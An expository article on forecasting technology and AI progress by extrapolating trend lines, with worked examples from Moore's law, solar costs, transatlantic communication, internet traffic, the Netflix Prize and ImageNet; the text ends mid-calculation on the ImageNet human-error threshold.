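# Trend-Line Forecasting of AI Progress: Which Breakthroughs the Lines Foresaw

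## How a trend line becomes a dated forecast

Trend-line forecasting estimates when a future technology will arrive by fitting a line to several years of measurements of some quantity, extending it, and reading off the date at which it reaches a chosen level. Engineers and economists have applied the method to computer chips and solar panels, among other technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists it with expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as one of the main ways to estimate when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. The method is appealing partly because it needs no theory of how the next advance will happen, but without such a theory it is hard to know when to trust the forecast.

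### From measurements to a date

The forecaster first chooses a metric, which for AI can measure either what goes into a system or what comes out of it. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, example after example, to bring the program's outputs closer to the desired ones. A common input metric is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual output metric is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Because the problems stay the same, forecasters can compare systems built years apart, at least until saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish one system from another.

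The next step is to choose a scale. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year forms an ever steeper curve on ordinary graph paper, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Straight lines are easy to fit and extend. The early part of an S-curve also looks nearly straight on such a chart. Percentage scores need more care because they cannot exceed 100, so a score that has doubled from 40 to 80 per cent cannot double again.

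With a logarithmic scale the line is

log y = a + bt

where y is the metric, t is the number of years since some starting date, a is the logarithm of the value at the start, and b is the slope. With natural logarithms the doubling time is ln 2 / b. The forecaster then picks a threshold, the level that is to stand for the breakthrough, and solves for t:

crossing date = (log threshold − a) / b

An invented series stands at 1 in 2010, 2 in 2012, 4 in 2014, 8 in 2016 and 16 in 2018. It doubles every two years, so the slope b is 0.347, and the intercept a is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The series reaches a threshold of 64 after ln 64 / b = 4.159 / 0.347, or twelve years, which gives 2022. Doubling the threshold to 128 adds ln 2 to the numerator and so delays the date by one doubling time, to 2024. A second forecaster starts from the same 2018 value but estimates a slope 10 per cent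 too low.

| Threshold | Doublings after 2018 | Date on the true slope | Date with the slope 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 2022.0 | 2022.4 |
| 128 | 3 | 2024.0 | 2024.7 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 2030.0 | 2031.3 |
| 16,384 | 10 | 2038.0 | 2040.2 |

The same small mistake shifts the forecast date by five months for the nearest threshold and by more than two years for the furthest. By 2038, the second forecaster's value is half the true value.

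If two people disagree tenfold about the threshold that matters, their forecast dates are 3.3 doubling times apart, however high the threshold is. That is more than six years in the invented series, but it would be about twenty months if the doubling time were six months. On a fast-growing metric, people can therefore disagree a great deal about what counts as a breakthrough and still forecast nearby dates, provided the line holds.

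### Moore's law

Moore's law is the model case for this method. In 1965 a trade magazine asked Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, rather than the most that could fit. Chips with fewer components spread the cost of a package over too few parts, and chips with more failed too often in manufacture. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled each year. Moore saw no reason why the rate should not hold for at least another decade, which gave 65,000 components in 1975.

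The forecast rested on little evidence. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origin of Moore's law, describes an internal draft with a line through five points dated from 1959 to 1964. The first point was a single transistor, so the forecast implied sixteen doublings, from 1 to 65,536. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that he had not expected the forecast to be very precise and had mainly wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits had a future.

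Moore's forecast was more accurate than he had expected. The most complex device on his 1975 chart was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number forecast, which put it one year behind a line that doubles yearly. Moore counted two components for each of the chip's 16,384 bits; counting one per bit would have put it two years behind. The metric had also changed slightly, from the circuit size with the lowest cost per component to the most complex circuit on sale, though Moore had argued that the two could never differ much.

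Moore (1975) revised the original forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* after splitting the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32-fold. Together these accounted for a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100, which he attributed to "circuit and device cleverness", much of it the removal of wasted space. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four. He expected growth to slow to one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

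In fact the slope changed at once. Moore had delayed the bend because he knew that Intel, which he had since co-founded, was developing two larger memories of the same type, and he expected them to keep the industry on the old line for a while. Then engineers discovered that stray radiation from the packaging erased data in such chips. The products never reached the market, so Moore's inside knowledge had made his forecast worse. He concluded in 1995 that he should have followed his own calculation. The industry had stayed very close to the slope implied by chip area and line width alone, and a 640-fold gain in sixteen years works out at one doubling every 21 months.

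Mollick (2006) found the law's glowing reputation hard to reconcile with this record, because Moore changed the rate after ten years. The objection is fair for long extrapolations. The 1965 line, extended to 1985, gives 67 million components, whereas the 1975 paper expected several million. But the line did well as a ten-year forecast from a handful of points. One success doesn't show how often such lines hold, and chips are a difficult test case because the industry later used Moore's law to set its research targets, so manufacturers were partly working to meet the forecast.

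### Testing the method on many technologies

A fairer test is to hindcast many technologies, including dull ones. This means fitting the line only to the data available at each past date and comparing its prediction with what followed.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six proposed laws for predicting the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of annual records for each. Two of the laws matter most. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so progress comes from making more units rather than the passing of time. For every possible starting year, the team fitted each law to the earlier data and scored its forecasts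 for later years by the error in the logarithm of cost.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two were close because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all the records, and when it does, both laws give the same curve. A later hindcasting study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and in the great majority of cases the two methods erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Data on production therefore do little to reduce forecast errors when a trend changes. More elaborate formulas did worse. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

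Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the better laws. Errors also grew steadily the further ahead the forecast was. For electricity from household solar panels, a line fitted to data up to 2009 gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The range widened from a factor of two on either side of the forecast to a factor of about five.

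### How fast the error grows

That solar forecast has an odd feature: it starts with a sudden drop. Prices had risen above the fitted line shortly before 2009, and the method sends them straight back to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argued for starting from the latest value instead. In their model, a random walk with drift, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock n:

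y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks have mean zero and variance σ². Nothing in the model reverses them, so if a shortage pushes the price up one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price.

The size of the forecast error follows in a few steps. The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it by averaging the last m yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in that average, so it equals the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m. Call this estimate μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is then y(t) + μ̂τ, and subtracting it from the true outcome leaves

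error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The first term comes from having the wrong slope. An average of m independent shocks has variance σ²/m, and multiplying the slope error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives σ²τ²/m. The second term is the sum of τ independent shocks and has variance σ²τ. Past shocks tell nothing about future ones in this model, so the two variances add:

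variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ equals m, meaning the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data reach back. At shorter distances most of the error comes from future shocks, which more historical data would not remove, while at longer distances most of it comes from uncertainty about the slope. The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 when m is 30.

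Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting 53 technologies. They used only five yearly changes for each fit and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in the real data tend to persist, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, though they could not distinguish this bias from chance up to eleven years ahead.

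The choice of technologies makes the method look better. The pair removed 13 of the 66 technologies in the database, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this on each technology's whole record, which nobody would have had at the time of the earlier forecasts. The result therefore describes trends that mostly continued, and gives no estimate of how often a promising early trend stops. Expert judgement does not obviously do better on such cases, though. The paper notes that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

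Solar modules make a good worked case. A watt of capacity cost $0.82 in 2013. The logarithm of the price had fallen by 0.10 a year on average over 33 yearly changes, with shocks of standard deviation 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, and the central forecast is a fall of 1.7 in the logarithm, to about 15 cents. The variance is

0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.0225 × 25.8 = 0.58

and its square root is 0.76. One standard deviation is thus a factor of 2.1 in either direction, a range from 7 to 32 cents. On this simple formula the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is a little over 1 per cent. Allowing for persistent shocks raises the standard deviation to 1.03 and the chance to about 5 per cent, the figure that Farmer and Lafond give.

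A dated forecast needs its error in years, which is the error on the line divided by the slope. On a line that falls by 0.10 a year, an error of 0.76 is 7.6 years. A 2013 forecast from this line that modules would reach 15 cents in 2030 should have included a margin of about eight years either way, or about ten with the correction for persistence.

In the hindcasting data, faster trends give only somewhat more precise dates. A steeper line turns a given error in level into a smaller error in time, but technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, nearly in proportion. On the straight-line fit that Farmer and Lafond report, the ratio of the shocks to the yearly improvement is about 1.2 for a technology whose cost falls by 5 per cent a year and 0.8 for one that improves ten times as fast. With ten years of data and a threshold five years off, the simple formula then gives a typical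 error of two to three years in both cases. A faster trend does reach a given multiple of today's level sooner, so the forecaster need not look as far ahead.

### Three events that people call breakthroughs

Whether a line could have foreseen a breakthrough depends on what happened, and the word covers three quite different events.

Sometimes a measured quantity reaches a threshold, as when a chip holds tens of thousands of components or solar power falls to a chosen price. The quantity stays near its trend line throughout, and the event is notable for the level reached. The crossing and error formulas both apply to these events.

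At other times the quantity suddenly jumps away from its trend line, which is called a discontinuity. Historians of technology have measured many of these jumps, for instance in telegraph cables, by how many years of progress at the old rate each one equals. In the invented series above, the line gives 32 for 2020. A value of 256 in that year would be three doublings above the line, or six years of progress at the old rate, and a forecast that dated 256 to 2026 would have been six years late. Extrapolation assumes continuity and, as Sarma and colleagues point out, cannot predict sudden breakthroughs or plateaus. The error formula does not help much either, because σ comes from years without such a jump.

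Finally, an ability may appear that nobody was plotting. Moore correctly predicted in 1965 that integrated circuits would lead to home computers and portable personal communications equipment, but his plot gave no date for either. It showed the number of components per circuit, without marking the number at which a home computer would become possible or worth buying. He also wrote that an electronic wristwatch would already be feasible if it had a display, but extending his line could not have predicted when that display would arrive.

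To forecast when AI will reach some broad ability, a forecaster has to choose a benchmark score or an amount of compute to stand in for it. Sarma and colleagues describe the link between such measures and general intelligence as unclear, so a trend line may correctly predict when AI will reach the chosen threshold even though the threshold is wrong for the ability. Developers can also train their systems to do well on a popular benchmark, so that scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

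To judge how well a trend line foresaw a breakthrough, we need to know what line someone could have drawn beforehand, what date it implied, and when the breakthrough came. For the chip with 32,000 components, a line that doubled every year from 1959 implied 1974, and the chip came in 1975. Few cases are this simple. Often nobody drew the line at the time, and a historian has to reconstruct it from the data of the day. Choosing the threshold, the level on the line that stands for the breakthrough, is a greater risk, because a person who already knows the outcome can nearly always find some level that the line crossed in the right year. A threshold that someone wrote down in advance is much stronger evidence.

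## Telegraph cables and data links

Communication has one of the longest records for testing trend lines, and the result depends heavily on what the line measures. The telegraph of 1858 sent short messages across the Atlantic at a speed about two thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. But if the line measures how much information a link can carry over a distance, the best-fitting curve for 1840 to 2015 has no jump of even ten years' progress.

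### Ships and the first cables

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled both series to learn how often technologies advance well ahead of their trends. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the speed of the fastest system at each date that could have carried 140 characters across the ocean. The researchers chose that length somewhat arbitrarily, and it affects which system counts as fastest. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan over the 1858 cable took sixteen and a half hours to send, according to American Heritage's *time machine 65*. At that rate, about six words an hour, the cable would have needed about four hours for a 140-character message, but a ship that crossed in ten days would have been faster for any text longer than about 1,400 words.

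Before the cable, the fastest messages went by ship, so the researchers reused the crossing speeds from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*. They had too little data for the years between 1493 and 1841, so the continuous record covers only the 17 years before the cable.

Both series are part of a wider study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It measures each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, minus the years since the last record.

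Extending the trend line for ships would have put the 1858 cable's speed in about the year 3943, 2,085 years later. That cable failed within weeks, and the permanent one of 1866 was faster by another 1,335 years of progress at the old rate. The second jump is so large partly because AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* keeps the old rate of progress after a single jump and switches to a faster one only after two jumps in a row.

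The figure of 2,085 years holds only if ship speeds rose by a fixed number of knots each year. The cable was perhaps sixty times as fast as a ten-day ship, and ship speeds growing by even 1 per cent a year would increase that much in about 410 years. The ship line failed completely as a forecast of the telegraph under either assumption, but the exact size of the failure is not very informative.

With smaller jumps, the choice of curve can determine whether there was a jump at all. In *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent check on journey times around the world, Sempere estimated that one 1931 advance was 11 years ahead of trend on one model and 40.5 years ahead on another. The difference is larger for the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship that laid the 1866 cable. AI Impacts put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But those ships had been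 growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

The history of flight suggests that a forecaster might have foreseen the transatlantic telegraph cable by tracking the technical obstacle to it instead of the speed of ships. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, averaged 106 knots and came 351 years ahead of the trend for ships. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly more than a few hundred feet. Aircraft kept getting faster, but none of those gains entered the Atlantic speed record until aircraft had the range to cross, and then they all entered it at once. A forecaster who plotted the range of aircraft might have seen this coming. Similarly, the telegraph already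 worked on land and lacked only a cable that could survive on the ocean floor, and a plot of ship speeds contained no information about such cables.

### Bandwidth times distance

The second series measures capacity as the rate at which a link carries data multiplied by the distance it covers before the signal needs renewing. Engineers multiply the two because they can often trade one for the other. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses values for 1840 to 2015 read off a chart published by the optics researcher Govind Agrawal.

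Optical fibre came 27 years earlier than a simple exponential trend predicted. But the growth rate had been rising, and the logarithm of the data fits an exponential curve well. AI Impacts prefers this steeper curve, on which no technology was more than ten years early. However, the argument is weakened by the curve's use of data up to 2015. A forecaster in the early 1970s who used the simple exponential trend would have expected fibre's performance around the turn of the century.

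Gaps in the chart probably explain much of the 27 years, though, because it omits the smaller improvements within each broad type of system. The most advanced coaxial system, which entered service in 1975, carried 274 million bits a second with about a kilometre between repeaters, the devices that renew the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 million, but its repeaters could be ten kilometres apart. Multiplying capacity by repeater spacing gives fibre an advantage of about 1.6 times, or five years of progress at the 11 per cent a year typical of the time. In a 2023 notice on the page, AI Impacts warns of uncorrected errors but thinks they are unlikely to change the overall finding.

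Koh and Magee (2006) reached a similar view in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, using data series spanning more than a century for storing, transporting and transforming information. They found generally continuous progress in each function, whichever devices dominated at the time. Such trends can help forecasters predict how much data a link will carry in twenty years, but they are much less helpful for predicting when optical fiber will replace copper.

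The total capacity of cables under the Atlantic from 1956 to 2018 also had no jump of more than ten years' progress, even though the industry moved from copper to fibre. Capacity grew rapidly between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for some 15 years. The study's scoring counts only progress that comes early, so it ignores the stagnation and the series counts as smooth. A forecast that extended the line from 2001 would still have been badly wrong.

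### How often trends jump

The full study covers 38 trends, or 37 in an earlier count. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years, and five more produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 events put some measure at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were too uneven to make this very surprising.

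Besides the two cables, the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight, the ten largest were

- the Pyramid of Djoser, for height
- the Paris Gun of 1918, for the altitude of its shells
- the George Washington Bridge, for its span
- nuclear weapons, for energy per weight of explosive
- the intercontinental ballistic missile, for the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987, for its working temperature.

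Four of the ten concern speed across one ocean, so they are hardly independent evidence about technology in general.

These trends are also far from a random sample. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking acquaintances, posting questions on Facebook and Quora, and offering a bounty. It also searched for images of abrupt graphs, then kept the cases for which it could find data. About a third of the trends had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Because somebody already suspected these trends of jumping, AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Some series covered only short periods, so the study may also have missed jumps.

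Subject to those limits, the average trend had about 0.001 robust century-sized jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of one during a twenty-year forecast is about 2 per cent. But such jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points, so they could occur more often than the yearly rate suggests in a field that sets several records a year. They also accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in the average trend.

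The number of jumps varied greatly with the type of metric. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and had 73 of the 88 jumps of all kinds. Six trends tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and had only two. A plausible explanation is that a builder who wants the tallest tower can accept a higher cost and a less useful building, whereas improving overall performance usually requires improving many parts together. Six trends are too few to confirm this.

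A jump can also mark a lasting change in a trend's slope. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who accounted for the jump but kept the old slope would soon have predicted too low a record.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Forecasters of the late 1990s made the opposite mistake with internet traffic by projecting a short burst of growth far into the future. In April 1998, a United States Department of Commerce white paper reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days. In a mailing-list post, Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure through a paper by the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, then one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. Three days later, Odlyzko (2010) added that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been describing the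 capacity of UUNET's own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, tried to measure the traffic itself in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). They had only partial data because the government-funded backbone, the network of main long-distance links, had closed in 1995 and its commercial successors did not publish full figures. The five main public exchange points, where carriers pass traffic to one another, handled about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They guessed that half of all traffic stayed within one carrier's network and that 40 per cent of the rest passed through private connections. That left about 30 per cent for the public exchanges, which implied a total of roughly 4,000 terabytes a month.

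As a check, they estimated home use separately. Twenty million accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits a second, would generate about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total should be at least 2,000 terabytes. The two methods differ by a factor of two, which is imprecise but close enough to judge a claim that was soon wrong by a factor of a thousand.

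The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, or one doubling every 110 days. But it had doubled yearly from 1990 to 1994, and growth returned to about that rate in 1997. In the table below, both lines start from the estimate for December 1996, and the second column gives the later estimates from Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001).

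| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every year | Doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

The 100-day line was more than four times too high after one year and at least a thousand times too high after four. The yearly line stayed within the estimated range throughout. It also supported Coffman and Odlyzko's 1998 forecast that data would overtake voice on American long-distance networks around 2002. By the end of 2000, the internet and other data networks together carried 29,000 to 49,000 terabytes a month, against 53,000 for voice. Voice traffic had been growing by only about 8 per cent a year when they made the forecast, so data looked likely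 to overtake it in 2001 or 2002.

The failure of the faster trend line was clear even without inside data. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, half a billion users would each have needed about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically connected for less than an hour a day.

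Yet people kept repeating the claim. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that such growth would soon outrun the country's supply of fibre. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* found the same claim in *Business Week* in October 2000.

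Companies were meanwhile laying fibre for traffic that did not exist. Coffman and Odlyzko attributed the telecommunications crash of 2000 to investors discovering that the capacity existing and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Odlyzko was sure the claim had helped inflate the price of optical-networking shares. It is harder to say how much of the overbuilding it caused, because demand really was growing fast and the cost of sending a bit was falling exponentially, so companies had reasons to build even without the false figure.

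Part of the confusion came from treating capacity as a measure of demand. When the British academic network JANET doubled its American link in May 1998, a press release described brisk use of the new capacity, but daily records show that traffic rose by less than a third. On the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year from 1996 to early 2001, while traffic grew by a steady 88 per cent. Users wanted quick responses and were willing to leave much of the link idle to get them. A forecaster who inferred traffic from capacity would have overestimated traffic growth even with perfect data on capacity.

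Forecasters seem to have done better with the number of modems in the United States, which grew by about 60 per cent a year from 1965 to 1970. At that rate, the country would have had 200 billion modems by 2000. Forecasters around 1970 expected growth to slow to between 25 and 30 per cent a year, and it apparently did.

### Bandwidth and home video

Steady growth in bandwidth seems well suited to predicting when a service such as home video streaming will become practical, because the service needs a known data rate. According to Odlyzko's figures from early 2001, reasonably good compressed video took about 1.5 million bits a second. That was 54 times the speed of a 28,000-bit-per-second modem, so home connections had to double in speed almost six times.

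The date then depends on which growth rate the forecaster applies. If home connections had doubled in speed every year, as internet traffic was doing, they would have reached the threshold in late 2006. Coffman and Odlyzko also reported that local data bandwidth had grown by only about 30 per cent a year through most of the 1990s, and that rate gives 2016. Netflix began streaming films to its subscribers in 2007. The faster rate came much closer to that date, but nothing in the bandwidth data of 2001 showed that the growth rate of total traffic was the right one to apply to a household's connection.

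Even a correct trend line would have shown only when streaming became technically possible, not whether people would want it. Telephone companies tried several times from the 1960s to the 1990s to sell video calls, but customers mostly refused them, sometimes with hostility. In the early 1990s, companies lost large sums on plans to bring 500 television channels into the home. The designers of the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, had not considered email a necessary feature, but it became the network's most important use for two decades.

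Network engineers had long expected streaming audio and video to fill data networks. By 2001 the internet had grown enormous without streaming, and Coffman and Odlyzko thought streaming would probably never dominate traffic. They had been right about the growth of traffic when much of the industry was wrong, but video later became the largest part of internet traffic.

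## Data-science contests and image recognition, 2006 to 2017

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, research groups often tested their programs on different data, so their scores didn't belong on one chart. Contests solved this by scoring every entrant on the same data. The organiser publishes a large set of examples with the answers, then scores entrants on a second set whose answers it keeps back. The best score to date gives one point on the chart.

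The Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, and the ImageNet image-recognition challenge, which began in 2010, both left records of this kind. Early trend lines failed in both contests because progress slowed on the Netflix problem and sped up on ImageNet.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, wanted to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. On 2 October 2006 it offered a million dollars for a program with an error 10 per cent below that of its own system, Cinematch. Contestants received 100 million past ratings and had to predict about 3 million more. The error was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), an account by one of the contestants, gives Cinematch's error as about 0.951 stars and the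 target as 0.856. Slee (2007), who followed the contest on his website, noted that predicting each film's average rating gave an error of 1.054.

Each score revealed a little about the hidden ratings, so Netflix allowed only one submission a day. It also split the hidden ratings at random into two sets, one for the public leaderboard and one for awarding the prize, without telling teams which ratings were in which set.

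| Date | Best improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|
| Early November 2006 | 5% |
| Early December 2006 | 6% |
| About May 2007 | 7% |
| 29 July 2007 | 7.8% |
| 1 October 2007 | 8.43% |
| Spring 2009 | 9.63% |
| 26 June 2009 | 10.05% |
| 26 July 2009 | 10.06% |

*The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), written by three members of the leading team and a Netflix manager, gives the figure for October 2007. A straight line from zero through that result rises 8.43 points in 364 days, so it reaches 10 per cent after 432 days, in early December 2007. The first entry to pass 10 per cent came on 26 June 2009, a year and a half later than projected, according to the winning team's announcement quoted in *Cinematch++* (2009), a web discussion.

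Informed observers made worse forecasts. In late 2006 a data-mining newsletter asked its readers when a team would reach 10 per cent. Almost a third answered "never", according to KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2006), and the median date among the others was March or April 2007. Several teams had reached 5 per cent within weeks of the start, and many readers probably expected that pace to continue.

A straight line fit the first year poorly because more than half of the year's progress came in the first month. A line through only the last ten months gives April 2008, which is still 14 months early. Another option is a curve that rises by the same number of points each time the contest's age doubles. This curve gives November 2009, five months late, when drawn through the one-month and one-year results, but 2011 when fitted to all five results from the first year. A forecaster in 2007 could not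 have told from the data which of these fits to trust.

### Why progress slowed

The leading programs soon used most of the information that was easy to find in the ratings. One family of methods predicted a customer's rating of a film from that customer's ratings of similar films. Another, matrix factorization, gave each film and each customer a list of numbers, then predicted the rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The numbers were set during training, and some turned out to track recognisable qualities, such as whether a film was a teen comedy. The two methods caught different patterns, so teams combined them.

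By October 2007 the leading entry blended 107 sets of predictions, though Bell and colleagues thought relatively few of them accounted for most of the gain. Further progress meant finding weak signals the blend had missed. One model Sill especially liked used only the day of the week, because customers gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays. It predicted very poorly on its own but could still improve a blend. Sill joined a coalition that offered newcomers a share of the prize in proportion to the improvement they brought. Reducing the error by 0.0001 was worth about $7,000. The top of the leaderboard could go unchanged for weeks or months.

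Netflix also paid an annual Progress Prize, which required an error at least 1 per cent below the previous year's best. The 2008 winner must therefore have improved on Cinematch by about 9.3 per cent or more, roughly one point above the 2007 result. The first year had brought a gain of more than eight points. Some of the later progress came from modelling how customers' behaviour changed over time, and some from rival teams merging. By the end, the winners and the runners-up were both coalitions, with matching scores. The winners had submitted theirs 20 minutes earlier, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009).

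The ratings themselves probably also limited how accurate any program could be, because people rate the same film differently depending on their mood, and several members of a household may share an account. Slee cited earlier work on smaller collections of ratings in which even the best programs had not got below an error of about 0.73. If the Netflix data had a similar limit, the winners' 10 per cent cut in total error was about 43 per cent of the error that any program could remove. The choice between these two measures matters for a forecast, but nobody knew the limit, and in July 2007 Slee was unsure whether anyone could win the prize.

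The target was also a round number with no particular meaning for customers. Assuming normally distributed errors, Slee roughly estimated that a program with an error of 1.0 would predict 70% of ratings to within one star, and a prize-winning program would predict 76%.

### ImageNet and the jump of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that online workers checked and sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. The yearly contest used 1,000 of those categories and about 1.2 million training images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and about 20,000 images. Many ImageNet photographs showed several objects, but each had only one correct label, so a program could offer five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which all five guesses were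 wrong.

| Year | Winner | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% |

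Two contests later, in 2017, the winning error was 2.25 per cent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then ended the classification contest. They had replaced 321 categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012, so the first three results come from slightly different tests. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider them comparable because the size of the task stayed the same.

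The early winners used formulas designed by researchers to describe edges and textures in small patches of an image, and a separate program then learned to sort images by those descriptions. AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, learned directly from the pixels. It was a deep convolutional network, in which many small filters slide across the image and each responds to one local pattern. Several more layers follow, and the filters in each respond to combinations of the patterns found by the layer before. The network learns its filters during training, so researchers don't have to design them.

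AlexNet became practical thanks to a large set of labelled images and to graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The data alone can't explain why the jump came in 2012, because contestants had had a training set of similar size since 2010. When the Toronto team added further images from ImageNet, its error fell only from 16.4 to 15.3 per cent, whereas AlexNet had beaten the previous year's winner by nine points. The best of the other 2012 entries had an error of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, though the 2012 categories included many more breeds of dog.

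The basic idea behind AlexNet was much older. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions LeNet, an early image-recognition network that apparently dates from 1998. AlexNet therefore resembles the first transatlantic flights, which became possible only once existing aircraft gained enough range. The contest's error rate gave no indication of how close large networks were to being practical. A chart of the computing power available to train them might have, and forecasters later charted training compute, which grew rapidly after 2012.

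AlexNet's jump in image recognition was small by the standards of technological history. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that it equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate if the error rate falls linearly, four if it falls exponentially, and six if one divided by the error rate rises linearly. All three estimates are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. But the earlier trend consisted of only two contests, so its slope came from a single yearly change.

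### Forecasting when programs would match a person

Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the error of a trained person at 5.1 per cent, which gives a threshold for a hindcast. With only the 2010 and 2011 results, a forecaster would see the error falling by 2.4 points a year. It had another 20.7 points to fall, so the straight line takes 8.6 years and reaches the threshold in 2019 or 2020. If the error instead falls by the same percentage every year, the date is

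2011 + ln(25.8 / 5.1) / ln(28.2 / 25.8) = 2011 + 1.621 / 0.089 = 2029

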